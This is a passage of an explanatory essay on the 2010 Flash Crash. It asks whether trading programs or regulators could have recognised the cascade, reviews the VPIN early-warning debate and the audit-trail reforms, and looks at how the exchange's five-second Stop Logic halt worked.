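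Waddell & Reed had more reason to expect trouble, though of a smaller kind. It had used a gentler method in an earlier, slower sale, and anyone selling $4 billion of futures should expect to move the price somewhat. But expecting to move the price is very different from expecting buyers to vanish from two markets within minutes, and a firm that expected that would hardly have chosen to sell while it happened.

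As far as the evidence shows, nobody intended or foresaw the crash, although Sarao did intend some harm. His spoofing does not replace the explanation that sensible trading rules produced the crash. His false orders could move the price only because other traders' programs treated the orders in the book as genuine, which was reasonable on most days.

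## Could any single algorithm have recognised the cascade?

Nobody foresaw the crash, but a cascade is easier to recognise once it has begun. The E-mini fell steeply for about four and a half minutes before the trading pause, a long time for a program that reacts in milliseconds. Here, a program counts as recognising a cascade if a calculation on its own data distinguishes one from the alternatives fairly reliably and the program's rule uses the result.

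### What the data contained

The exchange's data feed showed the price and size of every completed trade and the ten visible levels of the order book, but Kirilenko and colleagues explain that it did not identify the buyer or seller. A program could also use data on its own orders and holdings, and usually prices from the share market.

| What was happening | Available to an E-mini program? | Source or nearest clue |
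|---|---|---|
| Waiting buy orders were disappearing | Yes, at ten price levels | Order-book feed |
| Volume was far above normal | Yes | Feed of completed trades |
| One seller had 75,000 contracts to sell | No | Selling that kept coming |
| High-frequency traders were trading largely with one another | No | Very fast trading at falling prices |
| Middlemen were near their inventory limits | No | A guess from recent selling |
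| Some active traders were about to stop | No | Fewer bids, after they had stopped |

The trade feed included all the "hot potato" volume that HFTs generated just before the pause, but not the traders' names, so a program could not tell whether new investors were buying or HFTs were passing the same contracts back and forth.

The Sell Algorithm was also harder to spot than its size suggests. About half of its orders were limit orders, and when a buyer accepts a waiting sell order, the trade appears in the data as initiated by the buyer. A program that measured selling pressure by counting sales to waiting buyers would have missed much of the largest sale of the day.

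### Noticing that something is wrong

Many share-trading programs paused on 6 May when they hit preset limits. Such a limit can stop trading without identifying the cause, but faulty data, a real catastrophe and a cascade can all trigger it.

There was some reason to suspect the data. Aldrich and his co-authors found that as the crash began, reports of some SPY trades reached the public feed later and later, so it carried increasingly outdated prices. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports were labelled as late, and the recovery began almost immediately. The three researchers call this finding preliminary and leave open whether the delays drove traders away or resulted from the frantic trading.

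A useful alarm also has to not go off on busy days without a crash. E-mini message traffic was high during the crash, but it spiked more sharply at around 2:20 p.m. on 9 August 2011, when trading remained orderly. A program that relied on message traffic would have given a stronger warning that day than during the crash.

Even a correct alarm did nothing to stop the fall, since the firms that heeded it withdrew their bids.

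### Telling a cascade from news

A price should recover after a cascade, but if bad news caused the fall, it will probably stay down and anyone who buys early will lose money. The two cases call for opposite trades, so a program had to distinguish between them to do more than stop trading.

Firms that traded on 6 May had trouble telling the cascade from a reaction to news. According to the regulators' report, as FOW quotes it, some feared an unknown catastrophe because prices were falling across many types of securities at once. That was a reasonable inference, since news about the whole economy moves prices together. But arbitrage between futures and shares means that a cascade does too, so simultaneous falls hardly help to distinguish them.

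Bayes' rule shows how much such evidence should change the odds of a cascade. It multiplies the odds before a sign appears by how much more likely the sign is in a cascade than in a fall caused by news. Suppose, using invented numbers, that news causes 20 sharp falls for every one that is a cascade, and that some sign, such as an unusually empty order book, appears in 60% of cascades and 20% of falls caused by news. Out of 2,100 sharp falls, 100 are cascades and 2,000 are caused by news. The sign appears in 60 of the cascades and 400 of the other falls, so when a program detects it, the probability of a cascade is 60 out of 460, or about 13%.

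More signs of the same strength would raise the probability quickly, provided they were independent of one another.

| Signs detected | Odds of a cascade | Probability of a cascade |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 20 | 5% |
| 1 | 3 to 20 | 13% |
| 2 | 9 to 20 | 31% |
| 3 | 27 to 20 | 57% |
| 4 | 81 to 20 | 80% |

Independent signs of a cascade are hard to find in a fast market. Thin order books, wide spreads and heavy volume tend to appear together whatever the cause, so the second and third add much less evidence than the table suggests. The absence of any headline is a better independent sign, and a gap between futures and share prices may be another. But a firm that fears it hasn't heard the news yet will not give much weight to two minutes without a headline.

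A probability of 13% is also too low to justify buying in most cases. If a buyer would gain as much in a cascade as they would lose after bad news, the probability of a cascade has to be above 50%. At 13%, the possible gain has to be at least 6.7 times the possible loss.

Developers also didn't know the right numbers to put into real programs. Aldrich and his co-authors call the Flash Crash unique in the history of US share markets. In April 2010, a developer trying to estimate how often a sign appears in cascades had no earlier example of a whole index collapsing and recovering within half an hour.

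### Finding a hidden seller

Research on large hidden orders suggests that fast traders can infer quite a lot from anonymous data, and that the programs could therefore detect more than the account so far implies.

Korajczyk and Murphy (2019), in *High-Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades*, studied about 1.2 million large institutional trades in Canadian shares from January 2012 to June 2013. The regulator's records gave each trader a code in place of a name, so Korajczyk and Murphy could follow both the institutions and the high-frequency market makers. When no large order was under way, the market makers typically shed 21.6% of a moderate position in the next 15 minutes, a rate that halves a position in about 43 minutes. When one was under way, they shed 32.4%, which halves a position in about 27 minutes.

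Korajczyk and Murphy attribute the difference to information that the market makers infer from the order. They found that public data on past price changes and on imbalances in trades and waiting orders predict when a large order is running. The more strongly these data indicated a large order, the more the market makers traded in the same direction as the institution. An E-mini program had the same kinds of data in May 2010.

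Detection can be slow, however. Van Kervel and Menkveld (2017), in *High-Frequency Trading around Large Institutional Orders*, combined the trading records of four large investors in Swedish shares with public data that named the firm behind each trade. Their sample covered 5,136 large orders from 2011 to early 2013, each split on average into 156 trades over a little more than four hours. As a group, ten big high-frequency firms at first traded against these orders, selling when the institution was buying. They switched to trading in the same direction only after an order had been running for more than about seven hours.

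To check that the firms weren't just reacting to market conditions, van Kervel and Menkveld picked out periods with similar volume, volatility and price changes but no order from the four investors. The firms traded against the market's direction in those periods too, but did not switch later. The switch therefore seems connected with the hidden order, although van Kervel and Menkveld do not claim to have proved that the order caused it.

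Detection that takes seven hours would have been far too slow on 6 May, when the Sell Algorithm finished in about twenty minutes. Even the 15-minute periods in the Canadian study are longer than the fall. But the Sell Algorithm also produced many more trades than an average Swedish order, with 6,438 matched by Nanex. If detection depends more on the number of trades than on the time elapsed, a few minutes might have been enough, though neither study tested this.

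In the Swedish study, high-frequency firms traded most heavily in the same direction as orders that turned out to rest on good information, where the price did not fall back afterwards. Given several hours, then, they had some ability to tell an informed trader from one who merely needed to trade. A similar ability would have been very useful in the E-mini market at 2:44 p.m. on 6 May.

The most relevant evidence comes from *Exploratory Trading* (Clark-Joseph, 2012), which used the complete record of E-mini orders and cancellations from 17 September to 1 November 2010, labelled by account. Clark-Joseph found that it is extremely easy to predict from public data whether the next orders to trade immediately will be buys or sells, but much harder to predict whether those orders will move the price, because that depends on whether other traders refill the order book after each trade.

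Some high-frequency traders seem to have tested the market with small orders. Of the 30 that Clark-Joseph identified, eight made money overall on orders that traded immediately, and all eight consistently lost money on the smallest of these. He argues that a trader would send a small order, check whether the order book refilled, and follow with a large order only if it did not.

In his model, the expected gain from a probe of one contract is:

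N × v × u × (1 − α) − α

N is the number of contracts the trader can buy or sell after the probe, v is the chance that predictable buying or selling is coming, and u is the chance that the book will not refill, in which case the price moves by one tick. α is the cost of trading one contract, in ticks. With N = 200, v = 0.5, u = 0.1 and α = 0.6 (numbers chosen only for illustration), the probe is worth 3.4 ticks, or $42.50. If the market becomes fragile and u rises to 0.5, the same probe is worth 19.4 ticks. Probing is therefore most profitable in the conditions in which a cascade can start.

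Clark-Joseph's test of the idea is persuasive. The change in the order book after one of the eight traders placed a small order helped to explain that trader's profits on later, larger orders, but little or nothing about anyone else's profits. We would expect this if the small orders gave the trader private information.

His data begin four months after the crash, so they do not prove that anyone was probing on 6 May. But if programs were using the same methods that day, some could probably have inferred within minutes that selling would continue and that the bids would not return. They could not have inferred how many contracts the seller had left or why it was selling.

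### Noticing one's own part in the fall

An HFT program had almost no chance of recognising that its own orders were feeding the fall, because its contribution was tiny. Between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m. the HFTs' net sales averaged roughly 30 contracts a minute for each firm, while the whole market was trading about 100,000 a minute. A firm that measured the effect of its own net selling would have correctly found almost none. The damage came from the combined sales of many firms, and no firm had the others' figures.

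The Sell Algorithm was much better placed to recognise the cascade. Its owner knew about the 75,000-contract order, which other traders did not, and the program had a record of every sale it made.

Clark-Joseph's work also suggests how such a program could have measured its effect. When somebody else sells and bids then disappear, both may be responses to the same news. Traders who know why they sold can rule out that explanation for their own orders. The Sell Algorithm could, for example, have chosen at random which ten-second periods to sell in, then compared how well the bids recovered in those periods and in the others.

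A test like that would have detected the immediate effect of the algorithm's sales better than the delayed effect of the volume loop. The algorithm did have the two figures needed to find signs of the loop, its own sales and the total volume, but it ran no such test.

### Would recognition have helped?

Even if a program had recognised the cascade at 2:42, the crash might still have happened. To stop it, the program would also have needed a motive to oppose the cascade and the capacity to buy enough contracts to make a difference.

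The research on hidden orders weakens the claim about knowledge, at least for the fastest firms, but the claim about motive holds up better. Suppose a program holds 250 contracts at 1,100, about an average HFT's share of the group's peak holding of 4,000, and can predict that the price will fall to 1,056. If it sells at once, it avoids a loss of $550,000. If it also sells another 250 contracts short and buys them back at the low, it makes $550,000. If it instead keeps its contracts and buys 250 more, its loss at the low doubles to $1.1 million.

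An algorithm that correctly forecast the recovery would still profit most by selling first and buying later. Markus Brunnermeier and Lasse Pedersen described this kind of predatory trading in 2005. In their model, as van Kervel and Menkveld summarise it, traders who learn that an investor has to sell will sell alongside it, pushing the price down further, and then buy from that investor near the bottom.

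Kirilenko and colleagues discuss a 2007 model by Pierre-Olivier Weill in which middlemen foresee that the selling will end, but still wait out the sharp drop. They buy while the price is recovering and sell once it is back at its old level. Real middlemen behaved a little better on 6 May, since both the HFTs and the market makers bought some contracts as the price fell.

Evidence from real markets also suggests that detection makes large orders more expensive. In the Swedish data, a substantial increase (one standard deviation) in trading alongside an institution's order was associated with about $4,480 in extra costs for the institution and $850 in extra gross profit for the high-frequency firms. The Canadian study comes closer to an experiment, because on 1 April 2012 the regulator began charging traders for each message they sent. High-frequency message traffic fell by about 20%. The effect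 of large institutional trades on prices then fell by about 15%, and by 28% for the institutions with the best record of profitable trading. Small trades became slightly more expensive because spreads widened.

### What fast traders did in later crashes

Fast traders might behave differently when the whole market is in danger than they do around an ordinary large order. Bellia, Christensen and colleagues (2020) address this in a working paper from Frankfurt, *High-Frequency Trading During Flash Crashes*. They searched the 2013 trading records of 37 large French companies and found 148 flash crashes, an average of four per company. Most people would not have noticed them. In one, shares in the engineering company Technip lost 2.35% in 15 minutes and then partly recovered.

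The French regulator had classified every trader as a specialist high-frequency firm, an investment bank with high-frequency activity, or a slower trader. Bellia and colleagues found that fast trading by the investment banks and their clients started most of the crashes. Market makers then made the falls worse, especially when several shares crashed together. Market makers at the banks began to sell, while those at the specialist firms pushed prices down mainly through their quotes. The slower traders did most of the buying, at discounted prices.

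These market makers had signed agreements with the exchange to quote prices for both buying and selling, and paid lower fees in return. That makes the result more troubling for the E-mini, where nobody had such an agreement. Bellia and colleagues think the market makers feared that the sellers knew something they didn't. The fear was sensible, because the researchers also found that the trading that started the crashes was based on information, though prices fell further than that information justified.

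Other researchers have reached milder conclusions, as Kirilenko and colleagues did about 6 May. Jonathan Brogaard and colleagues reported in 2018 that high-frequency traders on average supply liquidity during extreme price movements in a single share, but consume it when several shares move at once. In *Revisiting the trading activity of high-frequency trading firms around ultra-fast flash events* (2025), Desagre, Laly and Petitjean found no evidence that high-frequency firms trigger extreme price shocks, but found that the firms worsen them by adding to the imbalance between buying and selling.

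Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a crash. Brogaard and colleagues picked the most extreme ten-second price changes, whereas Bellia and colleagues looked for a sustained slide. On the day of Technip's crash, the largest ten-second drop came about an hour before the crash, so the two methods would have selected different events. Desagre and colleagues warn that the choice of method is critical. Many data sets also count only the specialist firms as high-frequency traders, leaving out the investment banks that Bellia and colleagues hold mainly responsible.

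The studies reach different conclusions about who starts these episodes, but they provide little evidence that fast traders will step in when many prices fall together. The French market makers sold even though they had an incentive to keep buying.

### How much buying would it have taken?

Even if the 16 HFTs had tripled their largest combined position to about 12,000 contracts, they would have covered only about a third of the 33,944-contract gap between fundamental selling and buying.

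With the E-mini at 1,100, a further 5% fall would have cost buyers $2,750 a contract, or about $93 million if they had covered the whole gap. That equals about 62 days of combined earnings for the 30 HFTs in Clark-Joseph's sample, which he calculated at $1.51 million a day before trading fees. The HFTs would also have needed about $153 million in cash for the exchange's security deposit, which was $4,500 a contract that autumn.

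The gap is only a rough guide to the buying needed, because a steadier price would have attracted fewer buyers but also kept some sellers from selling and some middlemen from leaving. The buyer also could not have known that the Sell Algorithm still had 40,000 contracts to sell after 2:45.

There were richer traders, and Kirilenko and colleagues found that the most active opportunistic traders built up large positions. But these were probably arbitrageurs, who passed the selling on to the share market instead of absorbing it. The market lacked traders willing to buy and bear the risk themselves.

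The argument from knowledge, motive and capacity holds for the programs that might have bought, but not for the Sell Algorithm, which was selling the most. It could have helped without any capital by selling more slowly, since its own sales during the fall were about as large as the gap. Its owner had a motive to slow down, because it was getting worse and worse prices for its contracts. The algorithm didn't even need to recognise a cascade, since a rule that slowed its selling after a sharp price drop would have worked.

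### The case for buying early

The argument about motive also has a weakness on the buying side, because buying during the fall turned out to be profitable. Somebody who bought the entire gap at 1,100 would have been down about $75 million at the low, but $22 million ahead minutes later, when the price was back at its 2:40 level of 1,113, and $38 million ahead at the close. The slower traders in the French crashes profited in the same way.

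*Large orders in small markets* (Capponi, Menkveld and Zhang, 2025) models competing market makers facing a large sale by an investor with no special information. In the model, such orders always benefit the market makers, and the pressure on the price can ease before the seller has finished, as it did on 6 May.

Buying from a fund that is hedging its portfolio and has no special information is good business, but buying from somebody who knows about a disaster is not. A trader's motive to buy therefore depends on how confidently it can tell the two apart. Better recognition of the cascade would have given some traders a reason to buy that they lacked on the day, although it would have given the quickest of them a reason to sell first.

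Many traders buying together might well have been enough to close the gap. Split equally among the 16 HFTs, it comes to about 2,100 contracts each, a lot for firms used to holding a few hundred. Split among the 5,808 opportunistic accounts as well, it comes to about six each, on top of what they already bought. After the pause, a modest increase in fundamental buying helped to close the gap, which also suggests that small purchases by many traders might have been enough.

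Buying was much safer for each firm if others bought too. If all 16 HFTs had bought 2,100 contracts each, the price might have held and all of them might have made money. A firm that bought that many alone would have covered 6% of the gap and lost $5.8 million if the price fell another 5%. So a firm could reasonably be willing to join a rescue but not to start one. Because the order book was anonymous, firms could have detected others joining only by seeing more bids, and bids were disappearing.

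## Could an observer of the whole market have seen it coming?

An observer with every trader's records could know things that no single program could. The CME had such records for the E-mini, and regulators could also demand records from brokers and share exchanges. But the best-known claim that somebody could have seen the crash coming relies only on public trading data. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2011) argued in *The Microstructure of the 'Flash Crash'* that a measure called VPIN, short for volume-synchronized probability of informed trading, showed a growing danger to market makers "in the hours and days prior to collapse".

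### How VPIN works

Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2012), in *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High Frequency World*, call orders toxic when market makers may be losing money to better-informed traders without knowing it. VPIN builds on an older measure, PIN, which is the fraction of orders that come from informed traders:

PIN = αμ / (αμ + 2ε)

Here α is the chance of news in a given period, μ is the rate at which informed traders send orders when there is news, and ε is the rate at which uninformed buyers and uninformed sellers each send orders. With α = 0.2, μ = 100 and ε = 40, informed traders send an average of 20 out of every 100 orders, so PIN is 0.2.

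Nobody can observe these quantities directly. But uninformed buying and selling should roughly cancel out, so a large imbalance between the two suggests that informed traders are at work. VPIN therefore uses the average imbalance:

VPIN = Σ |buy volume − sell volume| / (n × V)

The sum runs over the last n "buckets" of trading, each with the same volume V. If three buckets of 1,000 contracts have imbalances of 200, 400 and 900, VPIN is 1,500 / 3,000, or 0.5. It would be 0 if buying and selling matched in every bucket, and 1 if each bucket were all buying or all selling.

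Easley and colleagues use buckets of equal volume instead of equal time because important news tends to cause a burst of trading. Measuring by volume produces more readings when trading is heavy and bases each reading on a similar amount of information. They set the bucket size, V, at a fiftieth of an average day's volume and the number of buckets per reading, n, at 50, so a reading normally covers about a day. On 6 May, heavy trading produced 137 readings instead of the usual 50. By 12:17 p.m., each reading covered only the previous half-day.

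They also define information broadly. A large fund's plan to hedge counts because the hedging will move the price, even if the fund knows nothing special about what shares are worth.

Every trade has a buyer and a seller, so "buy volume" means the volume of trades that an impatient buyer started. The first version of VPIN estimated this minute by minute. If the price at the end of a minute was higher than at the end of the previous one, all of that minute's volume counted as buying, and if it was lower, all of it counted as selling. The 2012 version splits each minute's volume according to the size of the price change. Half counts as buying if the price doesn't change, and 84% does if it rises by one standard deviation.

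### How unusual was the reading?

According to the 2011 paper, VPIN was higher than 90% of all readings by 11:55 a.m. on 6 May and higher than 95% by 1:08 p.m. By 2:30, two minutes before the Sell Algorithm started, it had supposedly reached the highest level in the E-mini's history. López de Prado, who ran high-frequency futures trading at the investment firm Tudor, told Bloomberg that VPIN could have signaled the danger two hours ahead. He and his two co-authors had applied for a patent on VPIN and disclosed a financial interest in it.

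Andersen and Bondarenko (2011) repeated the calculation in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*. They also found that VPIN rose through the day, from below 0.40 in early trading to about 0.53 just before the crash. But it had been higher on 26 earlier days since January 2008, or about once a month. VPIN set a record on 6 May, but only after the crash was over.

The reading also depends on where the first bucket starts. Andersen and Bondarenko tried 400 starting points and got values between 0.52 and 0.56 for 2:30 p.m., and between 0.66 and 0.74 for 3:00. None of the 400 produced a record before the crash.

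Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2014) replied in an article also titled *VPIN and the Flash Crash*. They accused the critics of attacking "a methodology we do not advocate", said that independent research had confirmed their findings, and maintained that VPIN had stayed above its 99% level for more than an hour before the crash. In *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute*, Andersen and Bondarenko (2013) answered that they had delayed their article to test the newer version too, and that the newer version's readings before the crash were even less unusual. Their figures for both versions, based on about 600 earlier trading days, are as follows.

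| | First version | 2012 version |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all readings below the level at 1:30 p.m. | 95.3% | 78.7% |
| Earlier days with a higher reading than at 1:30 p.m. | 71 | 189 |
| Share of all readings below the level at 2:30 p.m. | 98.5% | 94.7% |
| Earlier days with a higher reading than at 2:30 p.m. | 26 | 49 |

VPIN produces about 50 readings a day, so readings in the top 1% can occur on more than 1% of days. Andersen and Bondarenko calculate that the 2012 version reaches its 99% level on 3.1% of days, or about eight days a year, and its 90% level on about 16% of days, or roughly 40 a year. Easley and colleagues had used the 90% level as an example of when a regulator might order a temporary halt.

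Both sides agree that VPIN was high before the crash, but they disagree about how rare such a level was. The critics have better evidence on this because they counted the days when VPIN was that high.

### Does VPIN measure more than busy trading?

Andersen and Bondarenko's more fundamental objection is that heavy trading raises VPIN even when buying and selling are no more unbalanced than before. In their example, a bucket of 1,000 contracts takes six minutes to fill. The first version of VPIN counts the 500 contracts traded in the first three minutes as buying and the 500 traded in the last three as selling, so the imbalance is zero. They then imagine the same trades happening faster, in the same order and at the same prices.

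| Speed of trading | Counted as buying | Counted as selling | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| 2 times | 300 | 700 | 0.4 |
| 3 times | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| 4 times | 800 | 200 | 0.6 |
| 5 times | 900 | 100 | 0.8 |
| 6 times | 0 | 1,000 | 1 |

At six times the speed, all the trades fall within one minute. The price ends that minute lower, so the entire bucket counts as selling. Even if a coin toss decided whether each minute counted as buying or selling, the average imbalance would be about 0.25 for a bucket that fills in ten minutes, 0.5 for one that fills in two, and 1 for one that fills in one.

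Between 2:40 and 2:55 p.m. on 6 May, each bucket of 40,000 contracts filled in less than a minute, so VPIN was bound to soar whatever the traders were doing. When Andersen and Bondarenko labelled fixed amounts of volume instead of whole minutes, the measure rose before the crash but did not reach extreme values. Over their whole sample, high readings of this version were associated with lower volatility afterwards.

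The 2012 version has a different weakness. It infers the imbalance from the size of price changes, so a volatile market produces high readings almost by definition. Volatility also tends to persist, so VPIN can predict it without detecting informed traders. Andersen and Bondarenko found that VPIN added nothing to the forecast once they accounted for how volatile the market already was.

Andersen and Bondarenko also checked how well each method identifies whether the buyer or the seller started each trade. The 2012 method mislabelled 8.3% of E-mini volume, while the standard method, which compares each trade's price with the previous one, mislabelled 2.3%. The errors grew as prices became more volatile. In *Assessing Measures of Toxic Order Flow and Early Warning Signals* (2015), they concluded that VPIN predicts volatility "solely because" of these errors.

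Easley and colleagues reasonably respond that an informed trader can also place an order and wait. A perfectly accurate method would have counted many of the Sell Algorithm's sales as purchases, because they came from limit orders. A method based on price changes avoids this problem, but then it is hard to say what VPIN adds to the price changes.

Andersen and Bondarenko tried a variant that looks more promising. VPIN ignores whether an imbalance comes from buying or selling, so random imbalances in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling out. When they kept the direction, the starting point made almost no difference. The measure showed selling building up from about 1 p.m. on 6 May, with a striking increase just after 2:00. They say this could, in retrospect, count as a forewarning, but worry that the measure may mostly follow the price.

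### The Berkeley tests

Researchers at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory used its supercomputers to test warning measures on much more data. In *Federal Market Information Technology in the Post Flash Crash Era*, Bethel, Leinweber and colleagues calculated VPIN for individual shares. For Accenture, which later traded at one cent, VPIN rose sharply at about 1:35 p.m., some 70 minutes before the worst of the crash. But a single trade of 470,300 Accenture shares, nearly a tenth of a normal day's volume, took place at almost the same moment, and Bethel and colleagues acknowledge that it may explain the jump.

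They also tested a measure of how trading is divided among venues. It is the sum of the squares of each venue's share of volume over five minutes, so it equals 1 if all trading takes place on one exchange and 0.25 if four exchanges split it equally. This measure also rose for Accenture before the crash, but it produced 298,956 potential warnings for S&P 500 stocks in April 2010 alone, or roughly 30 a day for each company.

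In a larger study, *A Big Data Approach to Analyzing Market Volatility* (2013), Wu, Bethel and colleagues applied VPIN to 94 futures contracts and about three billion trades from January 2007 to July 2012. They tried 16,000 combinations of settings, such as the size of the buckets and the level that triggers an alarm. They counted an alarm as false if the largest price move between any two trades in the period that followed was no larger than the average such move in randomly chosen periods.

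With the best settings, 7.1% of alarms were false. The median false-alarm rate across all the combinations of settings was about 20%. When an alarm required only a reading above the 90% level, 27% of alarms were false even with the best settings.

These rates are much better than chance. An alarm raised at random would probably be false more than half the time, since a few very large moves pull up the average. But an alarm counts as "true" if prices then moved more than usual, even without a crash. Wu and colleagues also chose the best settings using the same data they scored them on, so the 7.1% is probably optimistic for new data.

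Andersen and Bondarenko showed that this test is easy to pass. They used a simple alarm for S&P 500 futures that went off whenever volatility was already above its 95% level. Volatility was above average after every alarm, so the false-alarm rate was zero. The comparison is not exact, because Wu and colleagues tested many kinds of futures and shorter periods, but it still means the Berkeley result is not good evidence that VPIN detects something special.

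The dates of the alarms are more informative than the false-alarm rate. Wu and colleagues list 28 days on which VPIN raised an alarm for the E-mini. Twenty were in October and November 2008, during the financial crisis. Only one, 6 May 2010, had a flash crash. Another was 9 August 2011, when trading was busy but orderly. VPIN seems fairly good at identifying turbulent days, but most turbulent days do not bring a flash crash.

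### What could regulators see?

Wu and colleagues needed about 1.5 seconds on one processor core to calculate VPIN for five and a half years of trading in one contract, so computing power was no obstacle to watching the market live. Regulators' more basic problem was getting the data.

The CFTC and SEC staffs took almost five months to publish their full account of one afternoon. Wu and Simon, in *High-Performance Computational Intelligence and Forecasting Technologies*, mention that the volume of data was given as the reason for the delay. Bethel and colleagues instead blame the government's patchwork of old computer systems. The staffs described a similar difficulty in their preliminary report, writing that the collection of trading data was "neither standardized nor fully automated". They had to check the records of millions of trades in thousands of products, from many firms and venues,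 before they could use them.

Even the finished records disagreed. Bethel and colleagues compared how two commercial databases recorded that afternoon's trades in Apple stock at about $100,000 a share. Both listed four trades, but one database put all four at 3:29:30 p.m., while the other put two of them 15 and 20 minutes later. The regulators' report mentioned only two trades. Because seconds mattered in the crash, an investigator trying to work out what caused what could not simply trust the times in the data.

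On 26 May 2010 the SEC proposed a Consolidated Audit Trail, a single database that would follow every order in the US share market from the customer to the final trade or cancellation. The proposal would have required firms to report most of the data in real time, but the rule the SEC adopted in July 2012 gave them until 8 a.m. on the next trading day. The SEC approved the detailed plan in 2016, and brokers began reporting in 2020, a decade after the crash.

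The audit trail covers shares and listed options but not futures. It would have made the second crisis, in individual shares and funds, much easier to reconstruct, and might have shown which firms withdrew their bids. It would not have included the Sell Algorithm's orders, Sarao's orders or anything else in the E-mini. Because the data arrives the next morning, it could not have warned anybody on the day.

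The cost of the Consolidated Audit Trail and the personal information it collects have caused long disputes. In February 2025 the SEC stopped requiring brokers to report the names, addresses and birth years of most individual customers. In July 2025 a federal appeals court overturned the SEC's plan for funding the system because the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass all of their costs on to brokers. The ruling left the duty to report in place.

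### Explaining, warning and predicting

Slides from the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory compare market regulation with air safety. One US agency investigates plane crashes afterwards, while another monitors planes in the air. The audit trail helps with investigating a market crash afterwards. Live monitoring could be used to warn that a market is fragile or, much more ambitiously, to predict when it will collapse.

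By 2:30 p.m. on 6 May, existing measures already gave an observer good reasons to call the market fragile. The E-mini's order book was thin, and the VIX, the index of expected volatility, was unusually high compared with its average over the previous month. By 2:00 the VIX measured this way was close to its own 99% level, while the 2012 version of VPIN was only at about 80%.

Knowing how to respond was harder, because the first version of VPIN had been higher on 26 earlier days than it was before the crash, and none of those days ended in a comparable crash. Somebody who acted on every reading at least that high would have been right about one time in 27. Such odds may justify a mild precaution but not a drastic one. Bethel and colleagues suggest a "yellow light" that slows trading instead of stopping it, which would make false alarms less disruptive.

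A public warning might also make things worse. If a market maker learns that the orders it is filling are probably toxic, the sensible response is to bid less or stop bidding. Easley and colleagues hope instead that market makers who can measure the danger will feel safe enough to stay. In their 2011 paper they proposed a tradable contract based on VPIN to help market makers manage the risk. If it paid out when VPIN rose, it could compensate them for some of their losses. But the contract's value would depend on where the count of volume began and which trades the count included, and Andersen and Bondarenko warn that traders might manipulate it.

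Before the Sell Algorithm started at 2:32 p.m., an observer almost certainly could not have predicted the minute of the crash from trading data, because the data did not yet include the algorithm's orders. If the crash depended on that sale, as seems likely, a forecaster at 2:30 would have needed to know the fund's plans.

After 2:32, an observer with live data on each account would have had a better chance. The exchange could have drawn up Kirilenko and colleagues' list of 16 high-frequency traders before trading began on 6 May, because the list relied only on data from the previous three days. A running total of those firms' holdings would have shown them nearing their limits and then starting to sell at around 2:41. The E-mini reached its low about four minutes later, which was too soon for a committee to meet, but a computer could have acted in that time if somebody had already decided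 what it should do. The exchange's Stop Logic used no forecast and no information about anyone's holdings.

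## Did the five-second halt at the exchange stop the fall?

The E-mini reached its low for the day at 2:45:28 p.m., in the same second that its exchange halted trading, and it began to rise soon after trading resumed. According to FOW's summary of the regulators' account, selling pressure eased and buying interest grew after the pause. The timing is strong evidence that the halt stopped the fall, but a fault in share-trade reporting also changed at about that time, and most shares kept falling after the E-mini hit its low.

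### How Stop Logic worked

Stop Logic guarded against chains of stop-loss orders. The exchange's matching engine, the computer that pairs buyers with sellers, checked which waiting stop-loss orders the latest price would trigger and how far the price would move if they all traded. If the price would move more than six index points, the engine paused trading before those orders could trade.

Suppose the E-mini has just traded at 1,056. Buyers want 100 more contracts at 1,056, 200 at 1,053, 100 at 1,050 and 300 at 1,049. Three investors have stop-loss orders waiting.

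| Order | Trigger | Contracts | Where it would sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,056 | 150 | 100 at 1,056, 50 at 1,053 |
| B | 1,053 | 200 | 150 at 1,053, 50 at 1,050 |
| C | 1,050 | 100 | 50 at 1,050, 50 at 1,049 |

Suppose order A triggers order B, B triggers order C, and the last sale would be seven points below the current price. The engine pauses trading because that drop exceeds its six-point limit. The limit matched the range within which the exchange would not normally cancel a trade.

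The check applied only to imminent price moves, so the 57 points the E-mini had already lost since 2:40 had not triggered it. Another safeguard rejected any order more than 12 points from the latest price, but it didn't stop the fall either, because the permitted range moved down with the market.

According to Kirilenko and colleagues, traders can enter, change or cancel orders during a pause, but no trades take place. The engine then restarts the market with the same auction that opens each trading day, which collects the waiting orders and finds one price for them. The CFTC and SEC staffs reported that the pause would have lasted another five seconds if no trade had been possible within six points of the last price.

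The exchange originally designed Stop Logic for thinly traded contracts at night. It had paused CME share-index futures 28 times between the start of 2007 and 6 May 2010, including 13 times in the E-mini S&P 500. Twenty of the 28 pauses came when the stock market was closed. These pauses would test the halt's effect better than a single afternoon can, but the staffs' list gives only their dates and times, not the price movements that followed.

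### What changed in five seconds

Buyers must have added orders for at least 700 contracts during the pause, since buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 before it and 1,753 changed hands when it ended. That is far fewer than the 75,000 the Sell Algorithm had to sell, but it was enough to restart the market slightly above its low.

Aldrich and his co-authors found that after the halt, the large excess of sell orders in the order book shrank to its pre-crash level and then became an excess of buy orders.

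The spread reached about 11 ticks after the restart and did not narrow to its usual one tick until 2:50:40. The pause gave buyers a chance to return, but it did not restore the market's lost depth.

Five seconds is too short for a pension fund to decide that shares are cheap. The first new orders probably came from programs, or from people who had been watching the fall for several minutes and were ready to buy. Slower buyers could have arrived later, while the price was still low.

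### The late trade reports

The rival explanation concerns SPY trades made off the exchanges, for example at internalisers and in dark pools. These made up 18% of SPY's volume that day. Firms had to report these trades to the public feed within 90 seconds and mark any report that took longer.

At about 2:42:45, some of these reports began to run late, and the delay kept growing. Because the market was falling, a late report showed a price that was too high. The feed mixed late reports with current ones, so SPY seemed to jump up and down several times a second. Aldrich and his co-authors counted the quarter-seconds in which reported prices differed by more than 50 cents. They found 878 on 6 May and at most one on each of the other 33 days they checked.

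The order of events is important here, and the published accounts do not fit together perfectly.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:41 to 2:42 | The E-mini's steep fall begins |
| 2:42:45 | Some SPY trade reports start to run late |
| 2:45:28 | Stop Logic halts the E-mini at its low of 1,056 |
| 2:45:33 | E-mini trading resumes at 1,056.75 |
| About 2:45:48 | The faulty reports stop for about five seconds, and prices turn clearly upward |
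| 2:46:18 | The delay reaches 90 seconds, and firms begin marking reports as late |

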